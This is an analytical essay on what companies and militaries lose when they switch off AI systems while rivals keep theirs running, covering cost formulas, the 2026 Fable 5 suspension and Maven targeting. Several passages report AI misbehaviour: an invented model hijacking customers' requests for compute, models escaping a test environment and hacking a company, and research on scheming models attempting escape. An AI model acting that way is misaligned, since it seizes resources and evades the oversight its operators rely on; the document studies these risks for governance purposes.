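# Competitive and geopolitical penalties for switching off AI systems alone

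## What it means to switch off an AI system while rivals keep theirs running

A unilateral shutdown occurs when an operator switches off an AI system already in use while its rivals keep similar systems running. Companies and governments can usually turn off the AI systems they run, but one that does so alone may lose customers, investment or military advantage. The prospect of that loss may persuade it to keep running a system it believes to be dangerous. Researchers study this problem as part of AI governance, the study of how institutions should direct and restrain AI, and use many terms from game theory to describe it.

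*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a guide to handling AI incidents from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, illustrates the decision to shut down an AI system with an invented case. A user asks a company's newest language model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The model needs more computing power, so it breaks into the channel that carries other customers' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own problem. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of answers are unrelated to the customer's request, and an hour later about 30% are. By 5 a.m., the security staff have noticed that the unrelated answers all concern biological data. They suspect a hack but do not know who or what is behind it. The chief executive is asleep, and the security team's leader orders an emergency shutdown.

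Now suppose that two rivals sell models that do the same work almost as well. The signs of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developer intended) are as strong as before. But if the developer switches off its model, customers will now move to the rivals, perhaps for good, and the rivals' models may have the same fault.

### Four kinds of stopping

In the hypothetical case, the developer takes down its model, cancels planned training runs, and urges other companies to hold back comparable new models until someone has devised a test for the fault. These actions differ in who can take them and in what keeps running afterwards.

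Training produces a model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. A finished model can keep answering requests even if its developer never trains another, so a developer can stop either activity and continue the other.

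A pause halts training or development but leaves existing models in use. A developer can order one, and a government with the legal power can impose one. OpenAI paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after its models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and after early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August its largest planned run was still on hold. Work on customer-facing products continued throughout (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI also stopped some inference, but only in research clusters where models could run code or reach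 the internet.

A company that delays a release keeps a finished model from outside users. It can do this without telling anyone, although O'Brien and colleagues note that staff at leading developers have spoken publicly of holding models back for safety tests. The developer may still use the model for its own research and programming. A delay therefore prevents customers from misusing the model, but it may leave much of the danger from the model's own actions.

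Withdrawal takes a released model out of use. The developer can do this quickly when customers reach the model through its website or an API, an interface through which other software sends requests, because every request then goes through computers the developer controls. A cloud company that hosts the model may also be able to remove it. A government can also force a withdrawal. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to disable two new models for all customers while its other models stayed available, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

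A stand-down takes a military system fully or partly out of active service, and a civilian ministry can do the same with software it uses for tasks such as screening applications. The responsible commander or official makes the decision. The supplier can also cut off the service if the system runs on its servers, but an army that keeps the model's weights on its own machines can continue without the supplier's permission. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require partners who hold the weights to comply with shutdown decisions. That seems workable between two companies, but a defence ministry seems less likely to agree to it for a system on which its operations depend.

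Most of the public argument of 2026 is about pauses. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and accomplish much less than a joint one. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue, mocks opponents who keep rebutting a unilateral pause that almost nobody has proposed. The dialogue's pause supporter also points out that people in America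 and China could keep using the AI they already have.

The reasons for reluctance to pause training apply only partly to switching off deployed systems. A rival that continues gains ground in either case, but the timing and size of the loss differ. A company that pauses training still sells its current model and falls behind only as its rivals' next models arrive, while a company that withdraws its best model loses sales the same day. Only supporters of a pause can promise that existing services will continue.

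### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

All of the above assumes that somebody controls access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download them and run the model without its maker. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes such releases as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model later but can never withdraw weights it has released. After release, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor how people use the model or roll it back. It can publish a corrected version, but the correction reaches only those who choose to install it.

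The developer can still close its own service, which reduces use because many users will not bother to run a model themselves. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies.

Cloud companies offer one point of control over the largest models. Tse and colleagues observe that these models need a great deal of computing power and expertise to run. Most large-scale use of AI takes place in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help to trace a harmful copy and turn it off. However, each company could do so only on its own machines, and would first have to find out what its customers were running. Anyone with a saved file of the model and enough chips could still run it elsewhere.

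If a company shuts down its AI system, some competitors cannot do the same, even if they share its fears and want to help. The maker of an open-weight model can pause training or delay its next release, but it cannot take back a model it has already released.

### Absolute cost and competitive penalty

A company that shut down its AI system would lose revenue even if it had no rivals, and its customers would have to stop the work they were doing with the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break other companies' applications and, in some industries, lead to deaths or serious economic damage. These harms are absolute, in that they don't depend on what rivals do, and they grow as people come to rely on a system. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had built much on either.

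The competitive penalty is what the operator loses beyond this because its rivals keep their systems running. Suppose, using invented figures, that the developer's model earns $100 million a month and the developer withdraws it for three months. It loses $300 million in sales whatever anyone else does (the example ignores any savings on chips and electricity). If it stops alone, customers who account for 40% of revenue move to the two rivals and stay there for the following year, so the developer loses another $480 million. If both rivals stop for the same three months, most customers have no comparable alternative and return afterwards, but a few try an open-weight model, and the developer loses 5% of its revenue for the following year.

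| Who stops for three months | Sales lost during the stop | Sales lost in the following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $300 million | $480 million | $780 million |
| The developer and both rivals | $300 million | $60 million | $360 million |
| Every provider, open-weight copies included | $300 million | $0 | $300 million |

The bottom row shows the absolute cost. The penalty for stopping alone is the difference between the top and bottom rows, which is $480 million. If the three companies stopped together, that penalty would fall by $420 million, but the absolute cost would stay the same. The remaining $60 million of the penalty comes from copies that nobody can withdraw.

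The table counts only the developer's losses. Its customers can lose more when all three companies stop together than when the developer stops alone. A hospital that depends on the developer's model can switch to a rival if only the developer stops. If all three stop, the hospital needs a fallback model (an older or weaker one that takes over the work) or enough staff to do the job by hand. An agreement that protects the companies' market shares may therefore make the shutdown harder on everyone else. Fallback models are also not always safe to use. In the invented case, the developer refuses to bring back its earlier models until it knows whether they share the fault.

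The penalty can also shrink over time or even become an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues write that careless companies gain from a careful rival's shutdown unless and until a high-profile incident occurs. If a rival system that customers switched to fails publicly, the company that shut down early may win customers back and add new ones. But it has to survive until then, without knowing whether such a failure will happen.

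The same distinction applies to an army, though money is a poor measure of either part. The absolute cost might be that analysts must again examine satellite images by eye. The penalty is whatever an adversary gains by continuing to examine its own images by machine. If the army loses a battle as a result, it cannot reverse that loss the way a company can win back a customer.

### Why a working off switch may go unused

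The *International AI Safety Report* uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Operators could lose control to a system that resists them. They could also lose it gradually while every off switch still worked, if they decided each time that stopping would do them too much harm and then relied on the system a little more.

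*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, treats unwillingness to switch off a system as a cause of failure in its own right. The people in charge may recognise that they should take a system offline but decline because they depend on it. They may depend on it economically, for revenue or an edge over competitors, or operationally, to keep essential services running. Powerful investors may resist any limit on their returns, and managers who have staked their reputations on a project may be slow to admit that it has gone wrong. The competitive penalty therefore explains only part of the unwillingness. If all rivals stopped together, the fear of losing an edge would largely disappear, but hospitals would still need their software and managers would still want to protect their reputations.

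Redwood Research studies how developers could contain AI systems that work against them. Its *Catching AIs red-handed* calls it plausible that developers will stop using a model once they catch it trying to escape. Its *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* is more doubtful, and predicts that companies with strong evidence that their models have tried to escape "won't necessarily stop deploying them". It adds that these companies might sometimes be right, because a responsible company could judge that a model it knows to be untrustworthy is still worth running if the model's work greatly reduces the danger from AI systems that others have deployed.

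Any operator can defend keeping its system running by saying it is more careful than its rivals, but if they all believe this, most of them must be wrong. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each leading laboratory may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Felstead is writing about pauses in development, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a deployed model, because the company also has current income to protect.

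### Payoffs, best replies and equilibrium

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has three terms that describe the developer's position. One is payoff, which means everything an outcome is worth to whoever receives it. The developer's payoff from a shutdown includes both the lost sales in the table and the harm and lawsuits it avoids by no longer running a dangerous model. How much harm it avoids depends partly on its rivals. O'Brien and colleagues raise the possibility that all models above a certain size, or of a certain design, share a dangerous capability. In that case, departing customers take their work to systems that are just as dangerous, and the developer suffers the full penalty for a small gain in safety.

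A company's best reply is the option with the highest payoff, given what the others are doing. It may change when they change. For example, a company that would keep its AI system running while two rivals run theirs might prefer to switch it off if both rivals did. In an equilibrium, every company is making its best reply to the others, so none can gain by changing course alone.

An equilibrium under that definition need not be good for the companies in it or for the public. Felstead quotes Amanda Askell and co-authors on the collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. Axios calls the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example of such a problem. With somewhat different payoffs, the same companies would be in an assurance game or a game of chicken, where each company's best choice depends on what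 its rival does.

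## Estimating what a company loses when it withdraws a model

A company that suspects its model is dangerous may have only hours to estimate what it would lose by withdrawing it. The company can work out the sales lost during the outage fairly easily, but will find it much harder to predict how many customers will accept a fallback model, how many will leave for good, and how investors and staff will react.

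### A worked estimate

Suppose a product earns $10 million a day and its maker withdraws it for 19 days. If the company has nothing else to offer, it loses $190 million in revenue. If a fallback model keeps 80% of the revenue, the loss falls to $38 million. If 3% of customers never come back, and they spent as much as the average customer, the company also loses about $110 million a year of the product's $3.65 billion in annual revenue.

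In general form, the calculation is:

loss = R × D × (1 − k) + 365 × R × c × T

Here R is revenue per day, D is the length of the outage in days, k is the share of revenue the fallback keeps, c is the share of customers who leave for good, and T is the number of years they would otherwise have stayed.

In the example, the departures cost $300,000 a day, so after 127 days their total cost exceeds the $38 million lost to the interruption. Over a full year, they cost more than the interruption if just over 1% of customers leave for good. The estimate therefore depends mostly on c, the share of customers who leave for good, which the company cannot observe until months after it decides.

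The terms also affect one another. A good fallback gives customers less reason to try a rival, so c tends to fall as k rises. A long outage gives customers time to rebuild their software around another company's model, so c rises with D. A company that expects to lose 3% of its customers in a 19-day outage should expect to lose more in a three-month one.

The competitive penalty includes almost all of the cost of permanent departures and part of the cost of the interruption. If every rival stopped at the same time, more customers would make do with the fallback. If it kept 90% of revenue instead of 80%, the interruption would cost $19 million instead of $38 million. The $19 million difference is the part of the interruption's cost that comes from stopping alone.

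A fast-growing company has to compare its revenue with what it would have earned without the withdrawal, because revenue may keep rising even if the withdrawal does damage. The company may also save little on computing, since AI companies commit to large purchases in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion.

The effect on capital may be the largest loss. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in its share price costs shareholders $10 billion, over 50 times the $190 million in the example. But adding that fall to the lost sales would count some money twice, because a share price already reflects the sales investors expect. The company itself is also harmed, because it must delay raising money or sell more shares to raise the same amount.

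A lower share price also makes it harder to keep employees paid partly in shares, and the best researchers want to work on the best models. But some employees might leave if the company kept running a model they believed to be dangerous. There is no good basis yet for estimating the size of either effect.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The best evidence on these quantities comes from the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. A related model, Mythos 5, had the same underlying capabilities but fewer safeguards, and was available only to selected organisations. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, and the government learned of it.

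At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) identifies the directive as an "is informed" letter under the Export Control Reform Act. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports, without first issuing a general rule. The letter could apply to users inside the country because US law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

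The directive did not bar American users. Forrester's *Total Recall*, an analysis for business customers, explains that Anthropic could have kept serving them if it could have proved that it and its customers were keeping foreigners out. That would have meant checking the nationality of every user, including people who reached the models through other companies' products. Anthropic could not do this, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

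Fortune (2026) reported that the government put no similar controls on competing models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said could find the same software flaws. The shutdown was therefore unilateral, though Anthropic had not chosen it.

On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations, more than 100 of them according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for 19 days, with tighter limits on cybersecurity requests.

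### Lost sales

Later figures allow a rough estimate of the lost sales. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May (Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*), or about $129 million a day. The payments company Ramp tracks its business customers' spending on AI, and its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of their spending on Anthropic's models in the first month or so. If its share would have been the same in June, the suspension put about $15 million a day at risk, or $280 million over 19 days.

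Anthropic probably kept much of this revenue, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly older model at half the price. If they had moved all the same work to Opus, Anthropic would have lost about $140 million, or 0.3% of a year's revenue at May's rate. The actual loss may have been smaller. The Next Web notes that paying subscribers were due to get Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, so much of the use lost in the first ten days would not have brought in extra money.

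This estimate leaves out any new business that a successful launch would have attracted. Hammond writes that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's restrictions, and then rebounded. By July, revenue was running at $65 billion a year, 38% more than in May, so a comparison of only those two months would miss the effect of the suspension. The most optimistic investors had expected more than $80 billion, but the suspension probably explains little of the shortfall. Analysts and investors told Hammond that Fable 5 was selling slowly mainly because it was expensive and older models could do most of the work.

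Growth seems to have slowed more after the suspension than during it. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for July to September. If July revenue was a twelfth of $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion, then August and September averaged about $5.7 billion each. Mowshowitz points to complaints about Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5's rules on keeping customer data, and strong competition from OpenAI. Anthropic may therefore have lost more to ordinary competition than it did from going 19 days without its best model.

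### Whether customers switched

Ramp found no fall in the share of US businesses paying Anthropic. It rose 1.1 percentage points in July to 43.5%, and Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the August figure at 43.8%. OpenAI's share rose only 0.23 points in July. But a business that keeps its Anthropic subscription and moves half its work elsewhere still counts as a paying customer, so these figures could miss much of the switching.

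Data on use come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many companies' models and switch between them easily. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) measures each company's weekly share of the text that developers sent to models through the service. Anthropic's share was 19.1% in the week before Fable 5's release and 20.7% in the week of the release and suspension. It fell to 17.7% the next week and 17.6% the week after. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Anthropic lost share mainly to GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese developer Z.AI. But Z.AI released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began, so the effect of the suspension is hard to separate from the effect of the new model.

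| Company | Share, 9–15 June | Share, 23–29 June | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −15% |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −10% |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −16% |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −20% |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −28% |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +6% |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +55% |
| Z.AI (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | new |

Google, Tencent and MiniMax had no suspended models, yet each lost a larger proportion of its share than Anthropic did. The daily figures also point to GLM-5.2's release as the main cause. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the suspension, use of the older GLM-5.1 was below its usual level. It jumped on Tuesday, when Z.AI announced the new model. OpenAI's gain is more consistent with some Fable 5 users moving to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI started from a very small share.

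Anthropic's total traffic on OpenRouter fell from 5.95 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the week Fable 5 came out to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, which was still about a fifth more than in the week before the release. This suggests that Anthropic lost some of the gain from the launch but kept the customers it had before.

Another payments company, Slash, found much larger swings. Its *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of customers' AI spending rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30.0%. Among software companies and start-ups that spent significant sums on either provider, the proportion using both fell from 26.8% to 15.4%. These changes are consistent with some companies trying OpenAI during the suspension and then going back. However, total AI spending in Slash's data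 fell by almost 40% between May and June and then more than doubled in July. A few large bills could account for swings of that size, so the figures are weak evidence of how customers in general behaved.

The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, is an example of a large customer leaving. It fell out with Anthropic early in 2026 over the military use of Claude. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). It also said it would no longer depend on one provider. The department left over a political dispute, so this is little evidence of how many customers would leave after an outage. But it suggests that even a large organisation can move most of its work within a few months and may not move everything back.

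Forrester advises businesses to prepare for another suspension by testing fallback models and making it easy to send work to a second provider. These preparations reduce the harm to customers when a company withdraws a model, but they also make those customers easier to lose, since they will already have a rival's model working. If many businesses take the advice, the next company to withdraw a model alone could face a larger penalty than Anthropic did.

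### The effect on investors

Anthropic was preparing to go public when the order arrived. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had already estimated when the listing would happen and what Anthropic would be worth. It estimated both again on 18 June, while the models were still off.

| FutureSearch forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |
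| Median listing date | 20 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 |
| Late end of the range for the listing date | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Median value 90 days after listing | $1.05 trillion | $1.09 trillion |
| Low end of the range for that value | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Median annual revenue rate, May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |

These figures are one forecaster's judgements, and the ranges are meant to contain the true value 80% of the time. FutureSearch expected the suspension to make bad outcomes worse while leaving the most likely outcome almost unchanged. It attributed the small rise in the median value to SpaceX's successful listing. Its revenue forecast did not change, because Anthropic's popular programming tool, Claude Code, ran on models that the order did not affect.

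The listing was at risk mainly because Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its best product at short notice, and regulators might ask for more detail. FutureSearch thought one extra round of questions could push the listing into 2027. After the government lifted the order, FutureSearch raised the low end of its valuation estimate to about $720 billion, reversing about three-quarters of the fall. It did not expect a full recovery because investors now knew that such an order was possible.

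Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, appeared on 26 October. Reuters had seen the prospectus earlier that month, and Business Standard carries Reuters' account in *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic told investors about the suspension and warned that the government could take similar action again. It said such measures could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners, employees and investors, whatever the outcome.

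Anthropic also warned of "material revenue losses", but in connection with the president's order in February that federal agencies stop using its models and the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk that month. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) highlights a more general warning that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less regulated regions grow faster.

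Anthropic's offering still raised $81 billion. The company priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion and made the listing the largest on record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The shares opened 34% higher the next day, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

A listing in 2026 was the most likely outcome under both forecasts, so the listing doesn't show whether FutureSearch was right about the effect of the suspension. It does show that a 19-day suspension doesn't necessarily shut a company out of the capital markets. It is impossible to know whether investors would have paid more without the suspension. Even a 1% discount at that valuation would cost shareholders $15 billion, about 100 times the $140 million estimated above for lost sales.

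### Why another company could lose more

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was withdrawn. Forrester judged that most large businesses had not yet built it into their products, so few had anything to repair. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would break their software and give them a strong reason to find a replacement quickly. Once they had paid to switch, they would have less reason to return.

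Anthropic also kept its other models running. Opus 4.8 had been its best widely available model until that week, so customers went back to a product they already knew. A company that found the same fault in all its models would have nothing for customers to fall back on. In the formula, k would be close to zero and c would probably be much higher.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, could not take full advantage of the suspension. Its three new GPT-5.6 models were almost ready, but the government required a preview of their capabilities before wider release. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the wider release came only in July, when Fable 5 was already back, so OpenAI could offer the public only GPT-5.5 during the suspension. After GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI's revenue grew 35% in less than two months, according to Hammond. If it had come out in mid-June, more of Anthropic's customers might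 have left.

Customers also had reason to think the suspension would be short, because Anthropic called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. A customer who expects a model back within weeks may wait, but one who hears that it will stay off until somebody solves a hard safety problem has to make other plans. In one respect the case could exaggerate the penalty, because Anthropic had no chance to warn customers. With a week's notice, it could have helped them move to Opus before the cutoff.

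### A forced stop and a chosen one

Anthropic complied with the order but publicly argued that the flaw was minor and Fable 5 was safe to sell. A company that withdraws a model because it believes the model is dangerous cannot offer customers that reassurance. It has to tell them that a product they relied on has a serious fault, and they may wonder whether its other products have faults too. A government order may also excuse a company from contract penalties that it might owe after a voluntary withdrawal.

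Who gets blamed also depends on whether the company chose to withdraw the model. *Quantitative Analysis* followed discussion on two websites popular with programmers, and found that anger at the government peaked on the day of the order. Criticism of Anthropic grew later, and overtook anger at the government once Fable 5 had returned with new restrictions and limits on use. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model voluntarily, it would have had no government to share the blame, but it might have earned some trust.

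Investors worry after a forced withdrawal that the government will act again, whereas after a voluntary one they worry that managers will again put safety ahead of revenue. Shareholders who object to that can press for new managers. But a voluntary withdrawal gives the company more control over its losses, because it can choose the date, prepare a fallback and decide what would justify bringing the model back.

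The case offers little evidence about whether a company would make that choice. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Fear of losing customers could explain this, but so could Anthropic's stated view that the danger was small.

OpenAI chose to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, though not for safety reasons. When it released GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from the ChatGPT menu, while software developers could still use GPT-4o through the API. The replacement scored higher on most tests, but many users still objected. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, others had grown attached to its warmer manner, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users.

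A company estimating k therefore cannot rely on test scores, because customers may value something the tests do not measure. OpenAI could easily reverse its decision, since it had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product. A company that had withdrawn a model as dangerous would face the same complaints and could not answer them by restoring it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after two weeks' notice. By then, it said, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model on a given day. Most of the others had already moved to newer OpenAI models by themselves. A company loses much less if it waits for users to move before withdrawing a product, but this takes months.

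## Estimating what a state at war loses when it stands down military AI

A commander who stands down an AI system loses time and knowledge of the enemy rather than revenue, and the harm depends on what the enemy does next. The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for finding and choosing targets. The United States used Maven in its 2026 war with Iran and had to remove Anthropic's Claude from it that same year.

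### What Maven does for a targeting staff

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Google declined to renew its contract in 2018 after employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. The system now combines satellite images, video and intelligence reports on one map, suggests targets and helps staff pass them to the units that fire.

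*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps moved its targeting work onto Maven. In exercises, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had employed about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Without Maven, staff must collect and process the data, seek permission to fire, match a munition to the target and pass the permission on, largely by hand. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the corps wanted to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

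CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. A source quoted in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* said Claude was mainly used to search large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them. It could sometimes prepare the next strike in under four hours, whereas the analysis used to take days.

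A commander who switched Maven off would also break its links to other systems. CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) notes that the directive made Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. The more units rely on Maven for their picture of the battlefield, the more of them stop working normally when one commander distrusts it and switches it off.

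### A worked estimate

Suppose a commander has 1,000 targets, of which 600 are buildings and 400 are mobile missile launchers that will move within a day (these figures are invented). With Maven, the staff can handle all 1,000 on the first day. Without it, they can handle 100 a day, in line with the tenfold difference that CSIS reports. If the staff begin with the launchers, they reach 100 before the other 300 move, and then need six more days for the buildings.

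The stand-down therefore means that the commander misses 300 launchers, some of which will fire, and strikes the buildings up to six days late. The delay may matter little if the buildings are warehouses, but a great deal if they are air-defence sites that have to be destroyed before aircraft can fly safely. The number of targets processed per day is a poor measure of the loss unless the commander also knows which targets will still be there the next day.

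Most of this loss is absolute. The commander would lose almost as much if both sides switched off, because the launchers move whether or not the enemy has its own AI targeting system. The competitive penalty would be larger in a war between two armies with similar systems. The Iran war is therefore good evidence of what Maven adds to American operations, but we can't infer much from it about what the United States would lose if it alone switched off its systems in a war with China.

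The estimate also counts every strike as a gain. In earlier tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. The software has changed since then, but a slower process could still prevent some mistaken strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after early military AI was introduced, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The rise doesn't prove that the software caused it, but a commander who counts the enemy targets missed during a stand-down should also count the mistaken strikes avoided.

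### Why the manual fallback decays

The figure of 100 targets a day holds only if the army can still work as it did before Maven. If 20 people now do what 2,000 once did, the other 1,980 have moved to different jobs or left. Twenty people using the old methods might manage only 1% of the old cell's output. That is probably too pessimistic, because they would still have modern computers and communications. But their output would fall well short of the old level until the army found and trained more staff.

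When an army cuts posts, it also loses the skills that went with them. American soldiers usually change jobs every two or three years, so after a few rotations a unit may have nobody who has run the manual process. The written procedures also go out of date as the army changes its weapons, radio networks and rules on who may approve a strike. The US Navy, for example, largely stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s because satellite navigation was so reliable, then brought the training back in the 2010s because an enemy could jam or hack the satellites' signals.

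Automation can also weaken the skills of people who stay in their posts. John Hawley, a psychologist who spent years studying the Patriot air-defence system for the US Army, argued this in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Patriot crews spend long periods watching the system work and may then have only seconds to decide whether to overrule it. Hawley argued that this takes more expertise than operating a simpler system, but that the Army had trained its crews as though the job had become easier.

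The military equivalent of k (the share of revenue that a company's fallback keeps) is the share of work that staff can do without the AI system. This share shrinks each year that they don't practise. An army can slow the decline by regularly exercising with the system off and keeping a reserve of trained analysts. Both are expensive, and they seem least necessary when the system has been working well.

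### Why missile defence leaves less room to stop

If an army switches off software that plans supply deliveries, its staff can use spreadsheets and telephones. Some deliveries will arrive late, but the army can often make up the delay by sending more trucks the next day. The attacker in the worked estimate can also postpone a strike. A missile-defence crew has no such choice, because the enemy decides when to fire and a short-range ballistic missile arrives within minutes. Once a missile has hit a city, the crew cannot make up for the failed interception. (Nuclear launch systems raise a related problem over timing, with far higher stakes.)

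The Patriot batteries sent to Iraq in 2003 show how hard it is to hold back even part of such a system. On 23 March, a battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar and shot it down, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

A second fatal error followed on 2 April. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, a Patriot unit had its launchers on standby when a ballistic missile appeared to be approaching. An officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors killed the pilot of a US Navy jet.

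Iraq's air force did not fly during the invasion, so the Americans would have lost almost nothing militarily if they had stopped firing at aircraft. But that would not have saved either jet, because the system had classified both jets' tracks as missiles. To rule out such errors, commanders would have had to stop automatic fire against missiles as well, while Iraq was firing real ones at Kuwait.

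### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US military's removal of Claude in 2026 is a rare case of an armed force withdrawing an AI model during a war. It arose from a contract dispute in which Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon insisted on the right to any lawful use. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reproduces the orders that followed. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems.

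The United States attacked Iran the next day. Quartz reported that Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, was still using Claude for targeting and intelligence. Two sources confirmed to CBS News that the military used Claude in the strikes.

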